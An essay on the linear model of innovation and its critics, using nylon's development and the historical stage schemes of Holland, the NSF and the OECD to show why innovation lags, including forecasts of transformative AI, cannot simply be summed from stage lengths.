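# The linear model of innovation, its critics, and the division of innovation lags into stages

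## What is the linear model, and what does it mean to divide a lag into stages?

The linear model of innovation is an account of how new knowledge turns into things that people use. Godin (2006), in *The Linear model of innovation*, gives the usual order as basic research, applied research and development, then production and diffusion. Kline and Rosenberg, in *An Overview of Innovation*, argue against much the same model, which they draw as four boxes in a row (research, development, production, marketing) with arrows running only forward. The diagram has no path back to an earlier box after a failed test or a customer's complaint.

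Scholars still argue over where the sequence came from and whether anyone believed it in such a simple form, but it is still useful to forecasters. Decades can pass between a discovery and its wide use, and forecasters can use the stages to divide that delay into parts, each with its own length. Whether those lengths add up to the whole delay depends on how the forecaster defines the stages.

### The stages, followed through nylon

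The standard definitions of research and development come from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. Statistical offices use its manuals to decide what to count. Nylon fits the definitions unusually well because its maker, the American chemical company DuPont, began with research for its own sake.

The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* defines basic research as experimental or theoretical work done mainly to gain new knowledge of the foundations of phenomena, with no particular application in view. DuPont's chemical director, Charles Stine, proposed a programme of this sort in 1926, and the chemist Wallace Carothers left Harvard to join it in February 1928. He chose to study polymers, the very large molecules that make up rubber and cotton. Carothers thought polymers were true molecules, held together end to end by ordinary chemical bonds, while many other chemists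 thought they were only clumps of small molecules. He set out to test his view by building long chains himself (American Chemical Society, *Wallace Carothers and the Development of Nylon*).

Applied research also seeks new knowledge, but with a specific practical aim. In April 1930 Julian Hill, who worked with Carothers, touched a hot polyester with a glass rod and pulled out a thread. Once cool, the thread stretched to several times its length and became strong and elastic. But it melted in boiling water, so it couldn't be used for clothing. The fibre work later lapsed. In 1934 a new chemical director, Elmer Bolton, pressed Carothers to resume it, and the group began searching another family of polymers, the polyamides, for one that would survive washing and ironing. The bench work must have looked much like that of 1930, but this search was applied research because its purpose had changed,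 and the OECD classifies research chiefly by the expected use of its results.

An invention is the first working form of a new device, process or method. For nylon, the obvious candidate is a polymer the group made on February 28, 1935, from two chemicals with six carbon atoms each. The polymer, called "Fiber 66," was strong and elastic, resisted water and most solvents, and had a high melting point. DuPont chose it for full-scale production that July.

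Development, which the OECD calls "experimental development", is systematic work that draws on research and practical experience, produces some additional knowledge, and aims at a new or better product or process. Nylon needed a great deal of it. One of its two ingredients was still a laboratory curiosity. Lab workers increased their batches from one ounce to 2,000 pounds, according to *Nylon*, a history in the magazine Distillations. Engineers wanted to spin the fibre from molten polymer, which nobody had done before, but they found that nylon began to decompose and give off gas bubbles near its melting point. They solved this problem by keeping the melt under a pressure of 4,000 pounds per square inch.

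Production is the repeated making of the thing at scale. It began at DuPont's new plant in Seaford, Delaware, on December 15, 1939.

Innovation, in the narrow sense, is the turning of an invention into a product or process that someone sells or puts to use. The OECD's *Oslo Manual 2018* (2018) makes this step the dividing line: a prototype or a new idea counts as an innovation only once its intended users can get at it. Nylon stockings went on sale across the United States on May 15, 1940. (In a wider sense people use "innovation" for the whole process from research onwards, as the name of the linear model does.)

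Diffusion is the spread of an innovation among its users and the changes in work and organisation that this requires. By 1941 nylon had over 30% of the American hosiery market. The war then diverted nearly all nylon into parachutes, tyre cords and other military goods, and DuPont did not license outside producers until 1951. The OECD counts both the adoption of the product and the spread of the underlying ideas as diffusion.

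### A lag needs two events

An innovation lag is the time between two chosen events in a technology's history, so its length depends on which events are chosen. The table gives nylon's lag in years for three reasonable starting points and four reasonable end points, using dates from the American Chemical Society.

| Start | Nylon bristles in toothbrushes (1938) | Seaford plant starts (December 1939) | Stockings on sale nationally (May 1940) | Over 30% of the hosiery market (1941) |
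|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carothers starts on polymers (February 1928) | about 10 | 11.9 | 12.3 | about 13 |
| Hill draws the first fibre (April 1930) | about 8 | 9.6 | 10.0 | about 11 |
| The group makes fiber 66 (February 1935) | about 3 | 4.8 | 5.2 | about 6 |

Nylon therefore took three years or thirteen, depending on the dates chosen, and each starting point is reasonable. Bussard, describing nylon in the monthly *Engineering and Science* in November 1943, put its "real beginning" in 1930, when the group turned from theory to a practical fibre. The economist Enos (1962), in *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry*, counted eleven years, from 1928 to 1939. He defined the date of invention as when someone first conceived the product in roughly the form later sold. On that definition 1928 looks too early, since Carothers had no fibre in mind when he arrived. Starting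 from 1935 would have cut the figure by more than half.

A starker example from oil refining, Enos's own subject, is the Burton process, which broke heavy oil into gasoline under heat and pressure. Standard Oil of Indiana began to run it in 1913. Enos could trace it to an 1889 patent on distilling oil under pressure, or to the decision around 1910 to feed the still with one particular fraction of the oil. The lag is 24 years in the first case and three in the second. He listed both, and called his choice of inventions in general "quite arbitrary". An average lag depends on many such choices, whether the person quoting it made them or took them from someone else.

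### Three claims that a stage scheme can make

Someone who divides a lag into research, development and diffusion may be claiming any of three things. The classification claim is that innovation involves distinguishable kinds of activity. The order claim is that these kinds occur in a fixed sequence. The additivity claim is that the total lag equals the sum of the lengths of the stages. People move from one claim to the next without noticing, because a diagram of the stages as a row of boxes suggests all three.

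To see the difference, suppose a new paint takes four years of research, three of development and five of diffusion, or twelve years of activity in all. Here are three ways those years might fall, counting from the start of the work.

| Schedule | Research | Development | Diffusion | Total lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One after another | years 0–4 | years 4–7 | years 7–12 | 12 years |
| Same order, with overlap | years 0–4 | years 2–5 | years 4–9 | 9 years |
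| Research last | years 8–12 | years 0–3 | years 3–8 | 12 years |

Classification holds in every row, since anyone could tell which activity was which. In the middle row, the order also holds because the stages start in the right order and finish in the right order, but two of them overlap for three years, so the lag is three years shorter than the sum of the stages. In the bottom row, the order fails because the firm develops and sells the paint before anyone investigates why it works. The stages in that row still sum to the total lag, because additivity requires only that stages neither overlap nor leave gaps.

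Real technologies behave in all these ways. *Innovation is not linear*, a 2020 magazine essay in Works in Progress, gives the example of aspirin, which went on the market in 1899, while scientists explained how it acts in the body only in 1971. An important piece of research therefore came seven decades after the product, but the example does not show invention without science, because aspirin's makers had earlier chemistry to draw on.

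Nylon resembles the middle row. DuPont authorised the Seaford plant in October 1938 and began production there fourteen months later, but development continued during construction. Between 1937 and 1939, according to the West Virginia Encyclopedia, the company built four pilot plants at Belle, West Virginia, to work out how to make nylon's two ingredients. The first coating DuPont tried on the yarn corroded knitting needles and gummed up the machines. Thirty scientists eventually worked on a replacement, and they found one only when Seaford's structural steel was up and much of the equipment was installed. Adding the full length of development to the full length of construction would count some months twice and put the start of production up to fourteen months too late. Research also continued during the scale-up, when the chemist Paul Flory worked out a mathematical model of the polymerisation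 reaction that helped his colleagues stabilise it.

Gaps between stages cause the opposite problem, because they lengthen the lag without belonging to any stage. Kline and Rosenberg note that chemists had largely finished the basic research for synthetic rubber before the First World War, but natural rubber was cheap between the wars, and synthetic rubber became economically important only when the Second World War cut the supply of natural rubber.

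OECD statisticians still use the categories of basic research, applied research and experimental development, but they warn that the list does not imply a sequence. Development can inform basic research, and basic research can lead directly to a product. The order does not matter for the OECD's manual because its purpose is to classify activities and spending, which can be done whatever the order of events. Classification still takes judgement, since the same staff in the same unit may do all three kinds of work.

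Critics of the linear model mostly dispute the order claim. Kline and Rosenberg's replacement, the chain-linked model, puts design at the centre, joins the steps by feedback and lets engineers call on research at any point. Balconi, Brusoni and Orsenigo (2010) reply that many critics attack a caricature, and that a refined linear model can accept much of what they say. Both sides could be partly right, since research may usually come before the products that depend on it even if the stages overlap. Works in Progress attributes clean handoffs, with no overlap, to the naive version of the model, and adding up stage lengths requires something close to them.

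### Why a forecaster wants the stages to add up

If additivity holds, a forecaster can simply identify the stage a technology has reached and add up the time that the remaining stages usually take. Suppose a technology in 2026 is one year into development, and comparable technologies have needed five years for development, two to set up production and ten to reach most of their users. Adding the remaining four years of development to two for production and ten for diffusion gives a forecast of 2042. But if the ten years of diffusion start in 2026, because customers are already using early versions while engineers continue development, the same stage lengths give 2036.

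The method also depends on the other two claims. The forecaster needs classification to tell which stage the technology is in, and a fixed order to know which stages are still to come. A further, large assumption is that stage lengths stay roughly the same from one technology to the next.

Enos stated the additive assumption explicitly and compared it with data, which few people who rely on it have done. He supposed that an innovation consists of many events in sequence, each taking a random time independent of the others. The lag is then the sum of those times, and by a standard result in statistics the lags of many innovations should form a bell curve. His sample of 35 products and processes, from the spinning jenny to xerography, had a mean lag of 13.6 years and a standard deviation of 16.3. A bell curve with those figures would put about a fifth of all lags below zero, which is impossible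 because a product can't go on sale before it is invented. Enos himself called this mean and standard deviation unlikely for a bell curve.

That is a poor fit, but it does not settle the matter. Enos chose cases whose dates were easy to find, and the fluorescent lamp's 79-year lag alone pulls both figures up. A lag could also be the sum of two or three very unequal stages and still give a lopsided curve. The exercise does show that adding stages together depends on many assumptions, any of which could fail.

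For AI, the question is whether forecasters can estimate the time until transformative AI (AI whose effect on the economy and society is comparable to that of the industrial revolution) by adding the lengths of three stages: research, product development and diffusion. If the stages overlap and affect one another, the sum will give the wrong date even if the length of each stage is right.

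## Where did the sequence come from, and did anyone hold it?

The oldest known version of the sequence was already a tool for thinking about lags. Maurice Holland published it in 1928 and called it the "research cycle". He ran the division of the US National Research Council that campaigned to get companies to open laboratories. The Council had started in 1916 as a group of scientists advising the government on the war, and took up this campaign in peacetime. Godin (2009), in *The Linear Model of Innovation (II)*, calls Holland's scheme the first of the linear models.

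### Holland's research cycle

The cycle has seven steps: pure science research, applied research, invention, industrial research (Holland's name for development), industrial application, standardization and mass production. Holland wanted to persuade executives that a laboratory would be profitable. He argued that research minimizes the time between a scientific discovery and mass production, which he called the "time lag". He judged whether research was useful to industry by whether it shortened this lag.

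As evidence, Holland claimed that five modern industries (electricity, cars, radio, electrochemistry and the telephone) had achieved in a few decades what had taken centuries in textiles, fishing and steel. Textile technology had "changed but little since the days of King Tut" until the mills took up research, after which their lag fell below fifty years. This comparison can't show that laboratories caused the faster progress, because Holland picked new industries that had already succeeded. Those industries could also use machine tools, capital and railways that weavers had lacked for most of their history.

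Holland's histories fit the seven steps only loosely, although he wrote that all five industries "closely follow the successive stages". For electricity, he matched pure science to Alessandro Volta, applied research to William Sturgeon's electromagnet (1825), invention to Michael Faraday's dynamo (1831), development to Siemens and application to Edison. He named nobody for standardization, and he listed Faraday, whom most people would call a pure scientist, as an inventor. His history of the car runs from Selden (1895) through the Duryeas and Olds (1900) to Ford (1903). All of them were inventors or manufacturers, so there is no scientist at the start.

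The dates are also unreliable. Godin gives Holland's date for Volta's discovery as 1779, 46 years before Sturgeon's electromagnet. But Volta built his battery around 1799. If 1779 is a misprint for 1799, the first stage of the electrical industry lasted 26 years.

Holland had forecasting in mind from the beginning. In an article that apparently appeared in The Atlantic Monthly in October 1928, he wrote that there was "no surer method of forecasting industrial futures" than to study the lag between a discovery in pure science and its use in industry. He expected that trained observers would soon predict the fortunes of industries from their research, using formulas as simple as those that governed trade in cotton and wheat futures. He thought bankers would inspect a company's research before lending it money.

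The sociologist William Ogburn, who had introduced the idea of a "cultural lag" in 1922, reasoned similarly in 1937. He wrote that an invention takes roughly a quarter of a century to reach a finished form and wide use, so people can anticipate its effects some years ahead. Ogburn's rule is more modest than Holland's because it requires only one average length of time and starts from an existing invention, whereas Holland's starts from a discovery in pure science, when nobody may yet know what the product will be.

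### How the stages became official categories

Holland gave a neater form to an idea that industrialists already believed. In 1920 C. E. K. Mees, who directed research at the camera company Eastman Kodak, described how a scientific department worked on a new product at laboratory scale and then passed it to a development department, which prepared it for the factory. Mees's stages partly reflected how a company divided work between departments. Companies record the dates of handoffs between departments, which may be one reason stages look easier to time than they are.

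In 1941 Raymond Stevens, a vice-president of the consultancy Arthur D. Little, introduced a study that the National Research Council had produced for a federal planning board. His five stages resemble Holland's, but he dropped invention and split development into bench research and a pilot plant. He also conceded "a wide difference of opinion" about where research and commercial development each begin.

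Many later writers trace the sequence to a more famous document, *Science The Endless Frontier* (Bush, 1945). Vannevar Bush, who directed American research during the Second World War, sent this plan for science to the president in July 1945. He defined basic research as work done "without thought of practical ends" and called it "the pacemaker of technological progress". He wrote that new products rest on new principles, which come from research "in the purest realms of science". He argued that companies would readily apply such knowledge but would not pay for it, so the government should.

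Bush argued for basic research on the grounds that technology draws on a stock of basic knowledge and will eventually stagnate if nobody adds to it. His argument does not arrange innovation into ordered stages or say how long any stage takes. He stressed "the variety of paths which lead to productive advance" and noted that many important discoveries came from experiments with quite different aims. He also acknowledged that nineteenth-century American mechanics had greatly improved technology by building on European science. His claim that technology depends on basic knowledge is weaker than the claim that innovation follows a fixed order, since a new product can rest on a fifty-year-old principle and have no research stage of its own.

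Bush came closest to describing a sequence when he wrote about medicine. He said that new treatments usually come out of basic studies, and that developing them then takes teamwork among medical schools, government and drug companies. His example was penicillin, which went from an early laboratory stage to large-scale production in a fraction of the time it would have needed without government coordination. If he was right, the length of a stage depends heavily on how urgently people want the result, and an estimate based on the average peacetime project would have been far too long for penicillin.

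In *Completing the Bush Model*, the political scientist Donald Stokes attributed to Bush the belief that discoveries become technology by moving from basic to applied research, then to development, then to production or operations. He added that the linear picture "came to be captured" as a simple graphic, which suggests that someone other than Bush drew it.

One of the people who did so was W. Rupert Maclaurin, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had worked on Bush's report as secretary of the Bowman Committee, one of the groups that prepared material for Bush. *A Road Not Taken* (Backhouse and Maas, 2017) shows that the people around the committee had different views of science. James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted conditions in which individual genius could flourish. Karl Compton, the president of MIT and a supporter of Maclaurin's research, preferred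 large collaborative projects with some planning, and he was interested in the whole chain from discovery to product.

Maclaurin had studied under Joseph Schumpeter, the economist who explained capitalist growth by waves of innovation. In the 1940s and 1950s he turned Schumpeter's ideas into a process of several steps, drawing on a history of the radio industry that was much better documented than Holland's sketches. Godin credits Maclaurin, rather than Bush, with founding the systematic study of innovation and proposing what people later called the linear model. Backhouse and Maas see a drawback in how the model separated scientific progress from economic progress, and they note that the historians and economists who had worked together in 1945 stopped doing so.

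The plainest official statement of the sequence is in *Development of National Science Policy* (1952), a chapter in the second annual report of the National Science Foundation, the agency that grew out of Bush's plan. Officials wrote that "the technological sequence consists of basic research, applied research, and development." They defined each stage and concluded that each "depends upon the preceding". They argued that progress would be fastest and cheapest if development began only after adequate basic and applied research. They also claimed that every dollar spent on basic research would save tens of dollars in development, but did not show how they had calculated this.

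Yet the officials did not strictly follow their own sequence. A few pages earlier, they had announced a study of high-temperature physics, chemistry and metallurgy because the problems in that field were critical to jet engines, rockets and guided missiles. Engineers were already developing these machines, and the Foundation used the difficulties they met to decide which basic research was urgent.

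The same chapter also used the stages to classify spending. When the National Research Council listed about 300 American industrial laboratories in 1920, it let each firm decide what counted as research. The Foundation instead gave federal agencies working definitions so that their figures would be comparable. In fiscal years 1951 and 1952, the agencies committed $638 million to research and development at nonprofit institutions: $147 million for basic research, $317 million for applied research, $131 million for development and $43 million for buildings and equipment. In 1963, the OECD set an international standard for such categories in the first edition of its Frascati Manual.

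| Scheme | Stages or categories | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Holland, 1928 | Pure science research, applied research, invention, industrial research, industrial application, standardization, mass production | To persuade firms to open laboratories |
| Stevens, 1941 | Pure science research, applied research, bench research, pilot plant, production | To survey industrial research |
| National Science Foundation, 1952 | Basic research, applied research, development | To argue for more basic research |
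| OECD, from 1963 | Basic research, applied research, experimental development | To count money and staff |

Godin argues that official statistics on research and development are a main reason the linear model survived criticism. In his account, scientists supplied the distinction between basic and applied research, industrialists and statisticians added development, and economists and business schools later added production and diffusion. Once governments collected figures on the first three categories, officials could compare countries and argue about how much funding each category deserved. Scholars who wanted data had to use the same categories. Models with feedback between stages lacked this advantage because statistical offices don't publish annual figures for spending on feedback.

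The argument is convincing about the categories but less so about their order, which the OECD itself disclaims. The statistics may have preserved only the classification, and readers may have inferred the order themselves, perhaps because the columns always appear in the same order.

The model's vocabulary has lasted. In a chapter of Kaldewey and Schauz's edited volume *Basic and Applied Research* (2018), Tim Flink and David Kaldewey count uses of the terms "basic research", "applied research" and "technological innovation". In English-language books, all three spread in the 1950s and 1960s and declined in the 1990s, about when scholars were pronouncing the linear model dead. But in a database of more than 35 million scholarly publications, the share that used each term in a title, abstract or keyword rose from 1991 to 2015. Flink and Kaldewey explain the model's persistence differently from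 Godin. They argue that it gives governments a simple reason to pay for basic research, as a public good on which any company can draw, and that nobody has produced an equally simple replacement. Both explanations could be right, and word counts can't distinguish between them.

### Invention, then diffusion

None of the schemes in the table includes a stage after production. Diffusion, the last stage that forecasters use, has a separate history, which *Invention, Diffusion and Linear Models of Innovation* (Godin, 2013) traces to a quarrel among anthropologists.

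In the nineteenth century, anthropologists noticed that societies far apart had similar tools, customs and stories. Some attributed this to independent invention, on the grounds that human minds work alike everywhere. Others, including Franz Boas, put more weight on contact, through which one society adopts what another has made. The anatomist Grafton Elliot Smith even traced civilization to a single centre, Egypt. Scholars reconciled the two explanations by combining them, so that somebody first invents a thing and other people then adopt it. From the 1920s, anthropologists and sociologists repeated this two-step sequence in many forms, and economists had their own versions by the early 1950s.

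Some of the anthropologists saw the second step, diffusion, as more than copying. Bronislaw Malinowski wrote in 1927 that people always readapt what they borrow, and he called diffusion "a truly creative process". If he was right, invention continues while a technology spreads, so the date on which diffusion begins does not mark the end of invention.

The two sequences also overlap after invention. In Holland's cycle, invention is the third of seven steps and is followed by development, standardization and mass production, whereas in the anthropologists' version diffusion follows invention directly. Suppose a technology takes 10 years to go from discovery to invention and 8 more to reach mass production, and a historian counting from invention finds that it took 20 years to spread. The total is 30 years. A forecaster who adds the 18 years to mass production from one source to the 20 years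 of diffusion from the other will get 38, because the 8 years between invention and mass production are counted twice.

### Was it ever a doctrine?

David Edgerton, a historian of British science and technology, thinks scholars have spent decades attacking a theory that hardly anyone held. In *The 'Haldane Principle' and other invented traditions in science policy*, he defines the linear model as a combination of three beliefs: that basic research is the main source of technical innovation, that innovation proceeds in sequence, and that these innovations are the main source of economic growth. He argues that no serious analyst believed this and that Bush's report does not contain it. He thinks academics invented the model in the 1980s as a description of the past, and that it was useful to them because it made earlier policy look naive and their own proposals look new.

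Part of the disagreement is about the name "linear model". Edgerton acknowledges "a few earlier references" before the 1980s, while Flink and Kaldewey say economists introduced the linear model in the 1950s and 1960s. Their word counts don't settle when the phrase first appeared, because they didn't count "linear model". The two datings are compatible if economists were drawing up stage schemes by the 1950s and the label caught on later, when critics such as Kline and Rosenberg needed a name for what they were rejecting. A search for "linear model" would also miss Holland's "research cycle" and the Foundation's "technological sequence".

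Edgerton's best evidence concerns what people in charge of research thought. In 1948 Sir Henry Tizard, in effect the British government's chief scientific adviser, said that for the country's industrial recovery "what is of first importance is to apply what is already known," rather than to expand research generally. Edgerton also points to the wartime projects that people cite as triumphs of academic science. British academics did not start the country's work on radar and had to be brought into it, and both radar and the atomic bomb project relied heavily on industry.

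Holland's paper is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of Edgerton's claim. Sixty years before the supposed invention of the model, an official of a national body published a list of ordered stages, asserted that five industries had followed them and used the list to recommend spending. Edgerton could reply that Holland does not fully match his definition, since Holland urged companies to do their own research and credited industrial laboratories with shortening lags. He could also reply that Holland was a promoter and not a serious analyst, and Godin, too, describes the cycle as an argument for building laboratories. This second reply is weaker, because promoters can believe what they say and the executives Holland addressed had budgets to spend.

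The Foundation's chapter is closer to what the critics describe. Its officials put basic research first, made every later stage depend on it and promised that a country that respected this order would progress faster. They were also defending a budget, because supporting basic research was the Foundation's job. They complained that most of the roughly $3 billion the United States spent on research and development in 1952 was tied to the particular goals of agencies and companies. This complaint supports Edgerton's view of where the money went, since the people who controlled most of it were not waiting for basic research to finish.

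A harsher form of the charge is that critics made up a straw man to weaken the case for public funding of basic science. The economist Christopher Freeman took a middle position in *The Greening of Technology and Models of Innovation* (1996). He admitted that a clear statement of the model from a firm believer was hard to find, but he thought Bush's report was perhaps the best source and concluded that critics had not simply invented their target. The Foundation's chapter would have been a better source, because it contains the explicit sequence that Bush left out.

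Several scholars believe that, in the anthropologists' quarrel, the supposed champions of independent invention also accepted diffusion, and that their opponents exaggerated the difference to set their own work apart. Critics of the linear model may likewise have exaggerated a belief that was real but loosely held.

The sequence can also influence people who don't endorse it. In a column for Times Higher Education, Edgerton observed that no academic would openly defend the linear model, yet standard histories of technology are built around it. They concentrate on rockets, nuclear power and computers, where academic research played a part, and neglect corrugated iron and asbestos cement. A forecaster who takes past lags from such histories will find research coming first more often than it does in technology as a whole.

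Holland and the Foundation clearly made two of the three claims that a stage scheme can make, classification and order. Neither made the third, that a lag is the sum of its stages. The Foundation's officials gave no durations, and Holland, who cared about time more than anyone else in this history, judged research by the length of the whole cycle. Enos stated the third claim explicitly, as an assumption, in 1962, and it has had even fewer declared believers than the sequence itself.

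## What did the critics put in its place?

The best-known alternative to the linear model is the chain-linked model, proposed in 1986 by Stephen Kline, a mechanical engineer, and Nathan Rosenberg, an economist, both at Stanford University. They limited their argument to commercial innovation because military projects put performance ahead of cost, though their examples include atom bombs.

### Feedback, design and stored knowledge

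The critics' simplest complaint was that the linear model has no feedback. Engineers don't know enough to get every design right the first time, so they have to learn from failed tests and disappointing sales. Kline and Rosenberg compared two early American passenger jets, the Boeing 707 and the Douglas DC-8. Boeing at first misjudged how large its aircraft should be and how far it should fly. Kline and Rosenberg thought the 707 did better perhaps mainly because Boeing corrected those mistakes quickly. But Boeing also reached the market first, so the comparison can't show how much the corrections helped.

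They also objected to putting science at the centre of the process, and put design there instead. Someone has to work out what a thing will look like before anyone can test, make or sell it, and that design does not have to begin with new research. It may be an invention, which they define as a new means of doing something that would not have been obvious beforehand to a skilled person. More often it is what they call an analytic design, in which engineers calculate how to rearrange or modify existing components to do a new job, or to do an old one better or more cheaply.

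Sometimes the design creates the need for research. Ludwig Prandtl, a German pioneer of aerodynamics, wanted to work out how air flows over a wing, but the existing mathematics was inadequate. He treated the thin layer of air next to the surface, where friction matters, separately from the air further out, where he could ignore it. His method later grew into a branch of mathematics called asymptotic perturbation theory, which finds approximate solutions to equations containing a very small quantity. Thomas Edison disparaged mathematicians, but he had to hire one to analyse the parallel circuit for his electric lighting system.

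In both cases the engineering problem came before the research. Kline and Rosenberg say there are many more such cases, but they don't count them. The closest their chapter comes to a count is Donald Marquis's tally of more than a thousand successful innovations. Nearly three quarters reportedly started from a perceived market need, and a quarter from a perceived technical opportunity. These figures cover only what prompted each project, and a company that sets out to meet a market need may still rely on decades of earlier science.

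Kline and Rosenberg divided science into the stock of knowledge already built up and the research that adds a little to it each year. Almost any modern design draws on the stock, and they thought it ludicrous to suppose that anyone could do important work using only the last two years' findings. But an innovating firm's staff already know most of what it needs, and much of the rest is easy to look up. Firms need research only when these sources fail. The belief that research starts innovation, they concluded, "is wrong most of the time".

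Their best-known example is the bicycle, which inventors developed without the relevant science. A member of the American National Academy of Engineering, an expert on dynamics and control, tried to analyse the stability of an ordinary bicycle with a rider and failed. A century after the bicycle's invention, Kline and Rosenberg knew of no acceptable analysis. By then manufacturers had made bicycles cheap and reliable through a long series of small improvements, and five-year-olds were learning to ride them. A good analysis now would not undermine the example, which requires only that the bicycle came first. The example is weaker as evidence that inventors can do without science in general, since bicycle makers could draw on what others knew about metals and mechanics.

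### The five paths of the chain-linked model

The chain-linked diagram has five kinds of path, the most prominent being the central chain of innovation. It starts from a potential market and runs through invention or analytic design, detailed design and testing, redesign and production, and distribution and marketing. This chain looks much like the linear model with a different beginning. Research, no longer a step in the chain, sits above it, with a layer of stored knowledge in between, so engineers can draw on both at any step.

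Feedback links run backwards along the chain. Some join neighbouring steps, so that a failed test leads to a new design. DuPont's search for a second coating for nylon yarn was one such loop. Others run from users back to the next round of design, as when Boeing changed the 707.

How often engineers must repeat these loops depends partly on the state of the relevant science. Kline and Rosenberg describe sciences as moving from description to classification, then to general rules, and in some cases to predictive models. Classical mechanics had reached that last stage, so engineers could calculate a great deal before they built anything. Because combustion science had not reached it, designers of jet engines had to build a combustion chamber, test it, and use the results to design the next one, which was slow and expensive. Developers of new alloys and drugs worked in much the same way. Kline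 and Rosenberg call this "guided empiricism" and point out that its success depends heavily on how quickly a team can complete each round. Splitting the work among separate departments makes mass production efficient but can badly hamper this kind of development.

The model is named for its links to knowledge and research, which run alongside the whole chain. Kline and Rosenberg illustrate these links with an engineer who wants a better carburettor, the device that mixed fuel and air in the petrol engines of the time. The engine should run very lean, with little fuel for the amount of air, to save fuel and reduce pollution. This requires the fuel and air to mix almost molecule by molecule, and ordinary carburettors fell far short of that.

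The engineer first asks herself whether she knows of a device that would do the job. If not, she asks well-informed colleagues, then searches the literature, and then consults experts in the field. These steps all draw on stored knowledge, and if any of them succeeds, she returns to her design without doing any research. She begins research only when they have all failed, because it costs much more and takes much longer. In the diagram, the arrow from research back to the design is dashed because the research may not produce an answer.

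In the real case behind this example, an inventor, M. R. Showalter, had already developed and patented an improved system, but the science that would let engineers optimise such devices did not yet exist. Either Kline or Rosenberg was proposing that the government pay for that research. If it succeeded, engineers would be able to design the devices faster and more accurately, but only some years later. Meanwhile, the American car companies were strongly resisting the new system. A forecaster would have had no good way to say which stage the technology had reached, because the device was already patented while the basic research was still a proposal.

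The kind of research that engineers need also changes along the chain. At the invention or design step, it may be indistinguishable from academic science. During development, it more often concerns how the parts behave together, such as whether a whole aircraft is stable, and during production it concerns cheaper ways to make components. Kline and Rosenberg thought the linear model had led people to underrate these later kinds. Anyone timing a "research stage" will probably stop measuring when development begins and miss the research that follows.

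Another path runs directly from new science to a radical innovation, which is closest to what believers in the linear model had in mind. The examples are semiconductors, lasers, atom bombs and genetic engineering. Kline and Rosenberg say such cases are rare but often create whole industries. Even these innovations need a design and a market, and the first version usually has little economic effect until people improve it, a pattern that Enos measured in oil refining. Forecasters are usually most interested in changes of this size, so this path may be common among the innovations they study, even though it is rare overall. The criticism that research seldom comes first is therefore a weaker objection to their work than it sounds.

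The remaining path leads from products back to science. Louis Pasteur needed the microscope and Galileo the telescope. By the 1980s, medical researchers had brain scanners and physicists were using computers to study turbulence. In their conclusions, Kline and Rosenberg add another path, the long-range research that companies support in the fields underlying their products, partly to follow what outsiders discover. That makes six kinds of path, including the central chain, although Kline and Rosenberg still speak of five.

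### Market pull, coupling and parallel work

Others had revised the sequence before Kline and Rosenberg. *Towards the Fifth-generation Innovation Process* (Rothwell, 1994) sorts earlier revisions into generations and gives approximate dates for each.

| Generation | Approximate dates | How the work runs |
|---|---|---|
| Technology push | 1950s to mid-1960s | Basic science, design and engineering, manufacturing, marketing, sales |
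| Market pull | Mid-1960s to early 1970s | Market need, development, manufacturing, sales |
| Coupling | Early 1970s to mid-1980s | From idea through development and manufacturing to sales, with feedback and with links to science and the market throughout |
| Integrated and parallel | Early 1980s to early 1990s | Departments and suppliers work on the product at the same time |

The market-pull model, also called demand-pull, is as linear as the one it replaced, but it begins with a customer's need instead of a scientist's discovery. Research departments respond to demand. Rothwell thought this was dangerous for companies, which could spend years adapting existing products and then be unable to cope with a radical change. Studies of many industries and countries in the 1970s led scholars to regard both technology push and market pull as extreme cases of a more general interaction between what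 is technically possible and what people want. Kline and Rosenberg called the debate between push and pull artificial, because a market need leads to a new design and a successful design then changes the market.

Coupling models added interaction and feedback, but Rothwell judged the process "still essentially a sequential" one. The chain-linked model is similarly sequential because its central chain has a definite direction, even though engineers often have to return to earlier steps.

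Parallel development changed the timing more. Western managers in the 1980s wanted to know how Japanese firms brought out new products so quickly, and part of the answer was that departments did not wait for one another. At Nissan, marketing, research, product development, production engineering, parts suppliers and manufacturing all worked on a new product together, and engineers and managers held joint meetings. This was also called the "rugby" approach, in contrast to a relay race, in which each runner waits for the baton.

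Parallel work is a bigger problem than feedback for a forecaster who adds up stages. If a firm does one thing at a time, the forecaster can in principle count every repeated test and still get the right total, but if six departments work at once, the sum is too long. Rothwell allowed for exceptions, writing that science-based industries such as pharmaceuticals did not need completely simultaneous development, though he thought some overlap was essential even there. Kline and Rosenberg had also mentioned parallel work as a way to save time, but warned that it was risky while the design was still very uncertain.

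Companies can also pay to develop products faster. Rothwell cites an estimate by Graves that cutting development time by 1% can raise its cost by 1 to 2% or more. If that held for larger cuts, finishing a five-year project six months early would raise its cost by at least 10 to 20%. He also reports a proposal that the curve relating time to cost is U-shaped, with very slow projects expensive too, though he doubted that a single curve would fit every industry. If he was right about the trade-off, the length of a development stage depends on how much a company will spend to finish before its competitors, as well as on how hard the technology is. An average from less competitive industries would then be a poor guide to a fiercely competitive one.

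### The case for a refined linear model

By the 2000s, criticism of the linear model was standard in textbooks. *Technology and basic science* (2014) quotes a 2005 summary by the economist Jan Fagerberg, which describes the model and then immediately gives Kline and Rosenberg's two main criticisms of it.

This habit irritated some scholars. In their 2008 working paper *In Defence of the Linear Model*, Balconi, Brusoni and Orsenigo asked why people were still so hostile to an idea that everyone already agreed was false. Like Edgerton, they thought critics were largely attacking a straw man, and they complained that few critics defined the model precisely. In their 2010 essay, they described the model in full, accepted some of the criticisms, and argued that a refined version of the model could absorb many of the rest.

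Balconi and colleagues also argued that the model implies no particular policy unless someone adds further assumptions. Fagerberg had observed that people easily take research to be the critical element because it comes first in the sequence, a view that suits scientists who want funding. The history of the model supports Balconi and colleagues, since Holland and the National Science Foundation drew different policies from similar sequences.

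Critics of the linear model also disagree about policy. In a 2015 post on the blog Nintil, José Luis Ricón compared several such critics. The science writer Matt Ridley concluded that governments should not spend heavily on basic science, whereas the economist Mariana Mazzucato found reasons for the state to invest in more areas.

How many of these objections a refined version of the linear model can answer depends on which claims it keeps. If it keeps only the claim that new products in fields such as chemistry or electronics depend on earlier scientific knowledge, feedback is not a problem, because engineers can go back and forth as often as they like after the science exists. The fact that most firms use stored knowledge is not an objection either, since most of that knowledge was once somebody's research. Prandtl's mathematics might also fit, if it counts as the result of one innovation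 and the starting point for later ones. The bicycle doesn't fit, so a defender would have to say that the model was never meant to cover it.

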